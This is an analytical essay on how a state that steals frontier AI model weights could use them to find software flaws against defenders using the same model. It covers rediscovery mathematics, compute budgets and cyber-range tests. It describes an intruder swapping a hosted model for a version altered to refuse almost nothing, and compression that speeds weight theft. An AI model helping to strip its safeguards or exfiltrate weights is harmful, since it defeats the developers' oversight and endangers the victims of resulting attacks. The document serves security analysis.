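# When a thief and the defenders hold the same frontier AI model

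## What a thief of model weights gets, and what the defenders still have

Large AI models can search software for security flaws, which a software maker can repair and an intruder can use to break in. The most capable models, called frontier models, mostly run on computers that their developers control. Customers reach them over the internet, so a handful of companies decide who may use them and for what. A developer would have no such control over a stolen copy. A state that stole a model could use it to search for flaws to attack, while software makers, maintainers of free software and network operators kept using the same model to search for flaws to repair. The outcome would depend on what else each side brought to the search and on what happens to a flaw after someone finds it.

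### A model is a file

The thief would copy a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers, and anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model on their own machines. Running a finished model is called inference. Engineers measure the input and output text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, RAND (2024) assumed about four tokens for every three words. Each token takes some computation, so the number of tokens a team uses on a task is also a measure of the processing power, or compute, behind it.

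Weights alone can only turn text into more text. To look for flaws in a large program, a model also needs a harness, which is software that opens files, runs tests, divides the work among many copies of the model and checks their results. Two teams with the same weights but different harnesses have different tools, and a thief may well get the weights without the harness.

RAND singled out the weights for protection because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief avoids. According to RAND, a thief then needs only the model's architecture and compute for inference. The architecture is the design the weights fit into. Developers find it harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. RAND put the price of inference at less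 than half a cent per thousand tokens, but that figure dates from GPT-4's generation. Even at a low price per token, a long campaign can be expensive, because a model that repeatedly reads through a large program to try different ideas uses millions of tokens.

### The life of a flaw

A mistake in a program that runs on millions of servers can go unnoticed for years. If an attacker can use the mistake to break a system's security, it is called a vulnerability, or simply a flaw. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, used one of them to find a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding a flaw does no harm by itself, because an attacker still has to turn it into an exploit, a working program or procedure that uses the flaw to do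 something the victim would not allow.

A software flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker releases a fix, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Attackers prize zero-days because even careful victims have no fix to install. A defender who finds a flaw normally reports it to the maker privately and publishes it only after a fix is out or an agreed delay has passed, a practice called coordinated disclosure. After receiving the report, the maker has to confirm it, write a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing else, and release it.

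A published fix doesn't protect a server until its operator installs it, and some operators take months. During that time the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it has been announced and the fix is public, but many machines still lack the fix. A thief therefore needs only a working exploit against one unpatched machine, while the defenders have to get the fix onto every machine that matters. Much of the defenders' work is reading reports, testing and scheduling. A model that is better at finding flaws does not shorten that work and may well lengthen it, because it produces more reports.

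### What the copy holds and what it lacks

A stolen copy of the weights has the full capability of the model at the date of the theft, but none of the developer's later improvements. The thief can run it privately, as often as their hardware allows. The developer has no account to suspend and no record of the thief's queries. The filters the developer uses to catch dangerous requests are also missing, because they run on its servers and are not part of the weights.

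Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a thief who copies the weights copies this safeguard too, but it is not much of an obstacle. In November 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to other developers' models, disclosed that an intruder had replaced a DeepSeek model on its service for 53 hours with an altered version that refused almost nothing. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's tests on two capability benchmarks showed no change in the scores. The model is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek, a Chinese firm, publishes its weights for anyone to run, and it is not among the strongest in the world. But the alteration required only the weights, which a thief would also have.

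In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a personal post he calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developer works. The thief does not get the engineers who know how the model behaves, or the next version, which the developer will finish some months later and supply to its customers. The stolen model stays as it was unless the thief can train it further. The thief does not get a data centre either. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could sell access to a stolen model at OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips. The same shortage would limit how much code such a state could search.

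Finally, a thief who steals the weights does not get the defenders' private source code, the human-readable text of their programs. A company that sells closed software can show its source code to the model, while an outsider usually has only the finished product.

Banerjee notes in passing that an intruder good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's other secrets too. This point deserves more weight than he gives it. Anyone who can copy a model can also copy its harness, which is software. Assuming that only the weights are stolen is a useful simplification because it isolates the effect of the model itself, but a real theft could be worse for the defenders.

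### What has happened so far

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, from national security staff to engineers at the leading laboratories. It ranked attackers by what it called operational capacity, from amateurs up to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and described five levels of security to defend against them. It judged that no laboratory could then protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and install.

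RAND counted the size of the weights in the developers' favour, because copying terabytes is slow and easier to notice. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open-weight model to a sixteenth of its size and, after some retraining, lost 1.6% in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. They calculated that compression on this scale could cut the time for an undetected theft from months to days. The calculation assumes the intruder is already inside the right server, and they ran the full test only on models far smaller than a frontier one. The result is therefore better evidence of how well size protects weights than of how likely a theft is. They also tested hidden marks in the weights that could let a developer recognise a stolen copy. Such marks would help to establish whose model was stolen, but would not stop the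 thief from using it.

As of late November 2026, the public record contained no confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's frontier weights. RAND knew of one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The press reports it cited concern a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt to access their weights. In a Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe, because a state that had stolen them would gain nothing by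 announcing it and the victim might not know.

Criminals did reach some weights that autumn, at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. It suffered two breaches in October, the first by a financially motivated group (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks at first reported no sign that anyone had touched customers' models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later statement to customers, which said the breach had affected "incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. A Chinese account, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes these as unfinished model weights. Victims such as Uber and Notion use AI but are far from its frontier, and half-trained weights give a thief little.

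#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The case most similar to a frontier theft involved unauthorised access to a model, with no copying of weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of zero-days in testing and had written working exploits for some. Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders, under a programme named Project Glasswing. On the same day a small group from a private Discord channel began using it without permission through a vendor's systems. A person working for a contractor appears to have helped, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used the model regularly for two weeks, and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April.

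According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the group's members told Bloomberg they had used Mythos for "building simple websites", and Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's environment. Nearly all of this comes from one Bloomberg article, which relied on the group's own account, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a Discord group had got in, China already had, but he was guessing and offered no evidence.

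Tech Brew also cited an Axios report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency charged with protecting critical infrastructure, did not have the model at the time, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it.

For those two weeks the intruders had the same model as the defenders, as they would after a theft, but it ran on machines they did not own, through access that somebody else could withdraw. Ordinary criminals often run into this limit. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The service that resold such access kept suffering outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys. A thief of weights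 can't be cut off this way, but has to pay for the computing. The power to cut off access also helps defenders less the longer they take to use it, and in April the intruders kept their access for two weeks.

#### Distillation

The other neighbouring practice is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing it to American models without permission. The advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Computer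 Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports figures that Anthropic published in February, which attribute more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to three of the six. The accusers have an interest in the matter, and Computer Weekly notes that the American firms also face complaints about taking other people's data.

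A distilled model has its own weights, and Brown and colleagues, summing up earlier research, write that such copies typically fall well short of the original. American officials' wording is consistent with this. In a memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote of foreign models that "appear" to equal American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to extraction. The developer can also interfere with distillation while it is happening. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* explains that the agencies advise developers to vary their models' answers or quietly pass suspects to a weaker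 model. Neither measure works against someone who holds the weights, who always gets the original model's true answers.

Distillation has one advantage over theft, though, because the copier can repeat it with each new release for as long as its accounts keep working. The agencies say that Moonshot drew on GPT-4o for its Kimi K2 model and later on Claude Fable for Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Fable is the model through which Anthropic made some of Mythos's abilities available to the public. Distillation captures only part of a model, but a complete set of stolen weights goes out of date.

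### Equal model, unequal everything else

We assume that the thief and the defenders hold the same weights on the same date and use them on the same software. A flaw is reachable if the model could find it in that software's code with unlimited compute. If both sides can read the same code, the same flaws are reachable for both. Security researchers call it rediscovery when two parties find the same flaw independently. If the defenders rediscover a flaw that the thief has been saving, and install a fix before the thief attacks, the thief can no longer use it.

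Compute determines how many of the reachable flaws each side finds. Labour determines how quickly defenders turn a finding into a fix and attackers turn one into a working attack, and the defenders need far more of it. A head start, the time for which defenders have a model before attackers have its equal, lets defenders who are given access fix flaws before attackers can find them with an equal model. In April 2026 CISA was behind, because people in a Discord channel had Mythos and CISA did not. Access to source code changes which flaws are reachable and favours whoever can read the program, but neither side has this advantage with open-source software, because its code is public.

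The defenders' remaining advantage is that they keep receiving newer models. This doesn't help them on the day of the theft. A year later, it could matter more than everything else if the newer models find and fix the flaws that the stolen model can find. But it could matter little if they mostly find flaws that the stolen model would never have found, while the ones it can find remain unpatched.

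## Two searchers of equal skill: the arithmetic of finding the same flaws

The thief can lose a flaw if the defenders also find it, so the thief's advantage depends on how much the two sides' findings overlap. Security researchers argued about this overlap long before language models could read code, and the early calculations were discouraging for defenders.

### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined two men testing Windows 2000. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. Brian works for the army and has to learn of each bug before Paddy does. The product has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied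 governments, which give him 10 million hours a year.

Anderson's printed result is that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, yet the probability that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%. Both of Brian's figures are ten times too high. With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, testers find one bug per thousand hours. Paddy's 1,000 hours give one bug, and Brian's 10 million hours give 10,000, which is 1% of the total. Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* tells the same story with the correct figures. Because Brian is even less likely to have found Paddy's bug, the correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion that an attacker with very modest means can break anything large and complex.

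In the textbook version, Anderson also lets Brian conscript all of Britain's 50,000 computer science graduates, which gives him 100 million hours a year, and writes that Brian will find Paddy's bug after ten years. This overstates Brian's chances. Ten years gives him a billion hours, in which he has a 63% chance of finding that bug. By then Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found them all is about 1%.

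Anderson considered what might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy can still find one a year with a hundred helpers. The makers could shrink the security-critical part of the system until testers can search all of it, though he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely. He was more hopeful about repairs that remove a whole class of bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into code a machine can run) might remove them all.

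Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy, but he still finds only 1% of the program's bugs, so he will seldom have found the one that Paddy found. A capable model running day and night could greatly raise Brian's share, and Paddy's too.

### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both search harder for software flaws. They count a zero-day for every flaw the attacker has found and the defender has not, and they treat everyone with an interest in fixing the software as a single defender. The expected number of zero-days is then the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

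In their example the program has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. If each side spends one unit, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws that the defender hasn't found. This peaks at 2.5 when each side spends five units. At nine units each it falls back to 0.9, and at ten to zero because the defender has found everything. When both sides have found few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more that the defender lacks. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain that only the attacker could have.

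Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The defender must be able to neutralise any flaw it finds, and to find every flaw given enough effort. At some lower level of effort, the attacker must be likely to know of a flaw the defender has missed. The attack must also achieve something if even one flaw is open and nothing if none is.

Their simple model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, and that findings grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that relaxing the first and third assumptions leaves the basic pattern intact. Automated search was primitive in 2019, and they were unsure which side it would favour in the short run. More capable tools would help attackers at first, but highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws as one another,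 which would help defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones arrived.

A stolen model makes the first two conditions harder to meet. A flaw that defenders have found can still be exploited until operators install a fix. And it is far from clear that anyone can find every flaw in a large program.

### A formula for the thief's private finds

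A small mathematical model can show how much each of these problems matters. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real program.

Suppose that the shared AI model finds flaw i at a rate r_i per unit of compute. If the rate is 0.1, a searcher meets the flaw once in every ten units on average. A search is a long series of small attempts, each with a small chance of success, and the chance that every attempt fails over A units is exp(−r_i A), where exp is the exponential function. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, uses the same expression for the chance that a bug survives a number of random tests. Let the thief spend A and the defenders D. The thief holds a flaw privately if the thief's search finds it and the defenders' search misses it, so the expected number of private flaws is

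sum over all flaws i of (1 − exp(−r_i A)) × exp(−r_i D)

With Anderson's figures, Paddy ends the year with 0.99 bugs that Brian doesn't know about. If a tool multiplies both men's hours by 100, he ends it with about 37. With a multiplier of 1,000, he has only 0.05, because Brian then finds each bug ten times on average and misses almost none. Brian searches for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy in all three cases, but as the total amount of searching grows, the outcome for Brian goes from bad to much worse to excellent.

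Defenders will have a smaller lead than that over a thief who has stolen a frontier model. The table assumes a program with 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find. The first column shows how hard the thief searches, measured as the average number of times the thief would find any given flaw.

| Thief's search (r × A) | Flaws the thief finds | Private flaws if both sides spend the same | Defenders' compute needed to leave under one private flaw, as a multiple of the thief's |
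|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 86 | 46 |
| 1 | 632 | 233 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 950 | 47 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 999 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last column falls steeply because the compute the defenders need barely depends on how much the thief uses. From the top row to the bottom, the thief's compute rises 700-fold, but the defenders' rises only threefold. To leave the thief almost no usable flaws, the defenders have to search the whole program thoroughly, whether the thief found ten flaws or 900. In this model, a thief who is short of chips finds fewer flaws, but the defenders need only a little less compute to leave almost none.

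An expected number just under one doesn't make the defenders safe, because the thief would have about a 63% chance of holding at least one private flaw, and one may be enough. To cut that chance to 5%, the defenders would need 76 times the thief's compute in the case where the table gives 46, and 9.4 times where it gives 6.4.

#### Easy flaws, hard flaws and unfinished fixes

In real programs, some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are easy, with a rate of 1, and 900 are hard, with a rate of 0.01. The thief spends one unit of compute and the defenders spend three. The thief finds about 72 flaws (63 easy and 9 hard), and the defenders find about 122 (95 easy and 27 hard). The defenders miss about 12 of the thief's 72, and 9 of those are hard.

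This would be a respectable result if the defenders had fixed every flaw they found. Suppose they have fixed only half. Then 30 of the 60 flaws that both sides found are still open. The thief also has the 12 that the defenders never found, for a total of 42 usable flaws.

If the defenders now double their compute, the thief still has about 40 flaws, but if they finish the fixes without adding compute, the thief has 12.

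The extra three units of compute find another 31 flaws. But the defenders had already found nearly all the easy ones, so most of the new ones are hard. The thief holds only about three of them, and the defenders fix half of those. Finishing the fixes instead would close all 30 flaws that both sides know. Even with unlimited compute, defenders who fix only half of what they find would leave the thief with 36 usable flaws, half of the original 72. If they fixed everything they found, they would still need about 220 times the thief's compute to find enough of the hard flaws to leave the thief with less than one private flaw.

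More searching can make things worse. If the 61 fixes in the example are all the defenders' maintainers can handle, and they pick flaws to fix at random, doubling the compute raises the thief's usable flaws from 42 to 47, because some of the fixes now go to hard flaws that the thief never found. Anderson anticipated a version of this problem when he joked that by the time Brian has been reporting for ten years, Microsoft has set its mail system to discard his messages.

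The defenders can do better by choosing which flaws to fix first. If they use all 61 fixes on easy flaws, the thief has about 34 usable ones instead of 42, for the same amount of work. The thief is most likely to hold the flaws that were easiest to find, and a defender can recognise these because separate runs of the model keep finding them. In practice, maintainers also have to consider how much damage a flaw could do, which the example leaves out. The example also leaves out time, so it cannot show whether a fix arrives before the attack.

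D includes only searching whose results reach the people who can fix the software, so an agency that lawfully uses the same AI model but keeps its findings to itself adds nothing to D. Anderson described an American intelligence agency that finds a way into Windows 2000. It could tell Microsoft and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, presents two game-theoretic models of this choice.

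### Few flaws or many

Nobody knows how many hard flaws a real program contains. The example had 900, so defenders with enough compute could eventually find them all. If a real program has an effectively endless number, Garfinkel and Dafoe's second condition fails, and the contest continues no matter how much compute both sides add.

The case for an almost endless supply of flaws goes back to Eric Rescorla, who studied databases of known vulnerabilities in the early 2000s. By Anderson's summary, Rescorla found that discovering vulnerabilities used up the stock very slowly, and that the rate of discovery may not have declined at all after allowing for sampling bias. Rescorla concluded that defenders who look for flaws hardly reduce an attacker's supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that their own model predicts this when both sides search very little, so data from that period can't show what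 happens with far more effort.

Older evidence from software testing gives Rescorla some support. If all bugs were equally hard to find, a program's failure rate would drop exponentially as testers removed them. Studies of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and many since, found a much slower decline. According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, the chance that the next test reveals a bug falls as k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant that depends on the program. The decline is slow because testers remove the easy bugs early and leave many harder ones.

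Suppose the defenders test for D hours and remove the flaws they find, and the thief then tests for A hours. Under this rule, the thief can expect to find k × ln(1 + A/D) flaws that the defenders missed, where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes from adding up k/t from D to D + A. The result depends only on k and the ratio of A to D, so better tools for both sides would not help the defence at all. With equal compute, the thief can expect to find 0.69k missed flaws, whether each side has spent a thousand hours or a billion. If k is 100, that is 69 flaws, and the defenders need about a hundred times the thief's compute to bring the expected number below one.

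The k/t rule can't hold forever, because a program of fixed size has a finite number of bugs and testers would eventually find the last one. Anderson claims only that the rule holds over a wide range. Garfinkel and Dafoe can therefore be right about the end of the process even if the k/t rule describes the years that matter in practice.

The counts of 2026 show that human researchers had been far from finding every flaw. Hackaday (2026) reported in November that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes since January, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before. TechSpot (2026) put the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, at nearly 2,000, up from about 500 in each of the past several years. Both outlets credit AI tools for the increase. Only a fall in these numbers, with the same model searching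 the same code, would show that the supply of undiscovered flaws was running low. The number of known vulnerabilities is also a poor guide to what attackers use. According to Hackaday, of the roughly 95,000 that received a catalogue number in 2026, only about 200 had entered CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

Anderson expected flaws in recently added code to cause most of a mature program's failures, and a maker that keeps adding features may never get ahead of attackers. But the maker has the new code first and can search it before release.

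Estimating how many flaws remain from how often two searchers agree can give a number that is far too low when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, take a second, and infer the total from the share of marked fish in the second catch. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the defenders find 122, the thief finds 72, and both find 60, which implies a total of about 146, but the program has 1,000. Both sides keep finding the easy flaws, so their results overlap heavily while more than 850 other flaws remain in the code. A high rate of duplicates therefore suggests that most of the flaws a current model finds easily have probably been found, but it doesn't show how many more a stronger model, or far more compute, would find.

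### How often people find the same flaw

All of this assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that among equally difficult flaws, the defenders are no more likely to find those the thief has found. Two studies from 2017 measured how often people find flaws that others have also found, and their results were quite different.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits that a private research group had accumulated, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris studied records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software such as browsers and Android, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

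The gap has a good deal to do with where each team looked. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that professional attackers had kept for themselves. They could count a rediscovery only when someone made it public, so they would have missed a second government that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Professionals also have little reason to keep a flaw that is easy to find. Herr and his co-authors started with flaws reported to software makers, in popular products that many researchers examine at once, often for a reward. The lower figure is probably closer to a careful thief's situation, although both figures predate AI tools by years.

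Either rate would leave the thief with most of the stockpile. If all flaws are equally hard to find, defenders who rediscover 5.7% of the stockpile in a year would need to search about 50 times as much to rediscover 95% of it in that time. At 15% to 20%, they would need to search 13 to 18 times as much. These figures are optimistic because the last remaining flaws would be harder to find than average.

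HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, worked with researchers from MIT and Harvard to simulate the market for zero-days. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, attackers and defenders in the simulation had 9% of their bugs in common in young software but only 0.8% in mature software. These figures are outputs of a model, not observations, but they fit the idea that searchers more often find the same flaws when the flaws are easy, since young software still has its easy ones. In *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne concluded that paying for better search tools would drain attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying for individual bugs. Defenders now have such tools, and a thief with the same model would have them too.

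### How often AI tools find the same flaw

In 2026, maintainers of widely used software began to notice duplicate discoveries of security bugs. Among them were the maintainers of OpenSSH, the program most administrators use to log in to distant servers. In the August announcement *OpenSSH 10.5 released*, Miller (2026) wrote that the project had seen "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. He inferred that attackers who report nothing can probably find these bugs too. OpenSSH therefore began to release versions more often instead of holding fixes for the next planned release. Hackaday found the same remark in the notes for another release in November.

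The Linux kernel's maintainers had reported shorter gaps between duplicate finds in the spring. During a discussion among open-source developers about whether to still keep AI-found flaws secret until a fix was ready, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that separate groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix. The kernel's documentation now instructs anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

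A gap of days is very different from the rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year that Ablon and Bogart estimated, but none of these statements gives a rate. Maintainers remember a flaw that is reported three times, and nobody can count the flaws that one person found and kept secret. The reports also concern some of the most heavily searched code, where many people were running similar tools in the same months. Miller doesn't say whether the second discoverer used AI. The maintainers' experience establishes that collisions have become common among flaws that current tools find easily, but it is much weaker evidence about other flaws.

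### One model on both sides

The thief and the defenders should find more of the same flaws when they use the same model. 100 flaws may be easy for each of two different models of equal skill, but not the same 100. If the thief in the example had a model as good as the defenders' but with an unrelated set of easy flaws, the thief would still find 72 flaws, but the defenders, with three times the compute, would miss about 63 of them instead of 12. A thief who copies the defenders' model also copies its blind spots, and most easily finds the flaws that the defenders have most likely found already. Real models are trained on much of the same text and code, so their easy flaws are surely related, and the number the defenders would miss if the two models were different lies between 12 and 63.

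Shared weights could increase the overlap further. If the thief gave the model the same instructions as the defenders and the model answered identically each time, the thief's search would repeat part of the defenders' search and find nothing new. In the example, if half of the thief's runs were such repeats, the number of private flaws would drop from 12 to about six.

In practice, the two searches can find different flaws for several reasons. One is that models normally choose each token partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can follow different lines of reasoning. This randomness is the best justification for treating the runs as independent draws, as the formula does. But it doesn't make hard flaws easier to find, and both sides will still find the easy ones.

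Prompts and harnesses can reduce the overlap more, because they change the rates themselves. A team that asks for memory errors in one component will find different flaws from a team that asks how a login could go wrong. A harness that runs the program to check each suspected flaw may confirm some that a simpler harness discards. Miller and Kroah-Hartman don't report which models, prompts or numbers of runs produced their duplicates, so we can't tell from their observations how much any of this reduces the overlap.

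Defenders can cover more of the program by varying their search, for instance by running several harnesses and rewording their prompts. A thief who wants flaws that stay unpatched has a reason to avoid the standard tools and obvious prompts, and to look where few others are searching. The thief would probably find fewer flaws for the same compute, but the defenders would also find fewer of those flaws themselves.

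## Compute: the UK's attack ranges and OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

A thief and the defenders can hold the same model and still spend very different sums on running it. The value of a bigger budget depends on how long the search keeps finding new flaws. If more tokens always turn up more flaws, the side with more chips stays ahead. If the model eventually finds every flaw it can, more chips only get a side to that point sooner, and a poorer side can reach it by taking longer. A British test of simulated attacks set off a public argument about this in April 2026, and an OpenAI search of the Linux kernel in October provided better evidence.

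### Ten attacks on a simulated company

Security testers practise on cyber ranges, which are networks built to be attacked. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports giving Mythos ten attempts at a range named The Last Ones. The range imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

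Mythos took over the whole network in three of the ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Models got further with more tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit. Mythos failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial plant. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

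Later models did better. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the institute's follow-up a month later, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With ten attempts each, the gap between three and six could be luck. But the results consistently favor newer models, and a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows newer models getting further on the same number of tokens. Someone who had copied the April version of Mythos would have had the weaker version within weeks.

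Nobody was watching the simulated networks, they lacked the security software that many companies run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. On a real network, a failed attempt may warn the victim, so a thief can't count on ten tries. But a thief can keep searching a program's code for flaws on private machines without warning anyone, so extra compute probably helps more with that search than with the attack itself.

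### Two views of what more tokens buy

The day after the institute published its results, Breunig (2026) drew a general rule from them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. He put the price of each attempt at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. Since none of the models given that budget had stopped improving, he concluded that defenders must spend more tokens looking for exploits in their systems than attackers will. The title refers to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, whose computers compete by guessing numbers, so whoever can afford the most guesses wins most often. He wrote that in security too, "You win by paying more." He added that an exploit's market value sets how much defenders have to spend, presumably because attackers would not pay more than that to find one.

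The range results don't support a conclusion this strong. They measure how far a model gets through a fixed chain of 32 steps, so they don't show whether it keeps finding new flaws in a program. They also include no defender whose spending could be compared with the attacker's.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, objected to the analogy itself. He argued that a computer guessing numbers is certain to succeed eventually, but a model looking for flaws may never find one, however long it runs. Each run may take a different path through the code, but the number of meaningful paths is limited. Once the model has tried them all, the search is limited by the model's intelligence. He expected the winners to be those with better models and faster access to them.

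His example was a flaw in OpenBSD that Mythos had found. A model has to combine three observations about the code to recognise it. Sanfilippo tried OpenAI's freely available 120-billion-parameter model, which is weaker than Mythos, and found that it sometimes flagged a suspicious spot without identifying why it mattered. He said somewhat stronger models are less likely to report anything there, because they make fewer wild guesses but still miss the real problem. By his account, running such a model forever would not help.

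#### What each view predicts when both sides have the same model

If Breunig is right, the richer side keeps winning even though both sides have the same model. His rule may even understate how much defenders need to spend. If new finds decline as slowly as software testers have measured, a defender who spends slightly more than the thief still misses many of the flaws the thief finds.

A poorer defender has much better prospects if Sanfilippo is right. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which the shared model can find 600, and each pass over the code has an even chance of catching any one of the 600. After ten passes, the defenders have missed fewer than one of them on average. A thief who runs a thousand passes gains almost nothing from the other 990. The remaining 400 flaws stay in the program, but the thief can't find them either until someone builds a better model or the thief steals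 one.

On this view, the defenders don't need more compute than the thief, but they do need to search until the model can find nothing more, and fix what it found, before the thief attacks. Compute still affects how long the search takes, so a thief with a thousand times the defenders' chips could find most of the 600 in an afternoon and use one that night.

#### Never, or very rarely

A flaw that a model finds very rarely is hard to distinguish from one it can never find. In a small test in 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model parts of the Linux kernel with no harness, as he describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. According to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, he first checked whether models could find a flaw he already knew about. In 100 runs each, o3 found it eight times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times and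 the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never.

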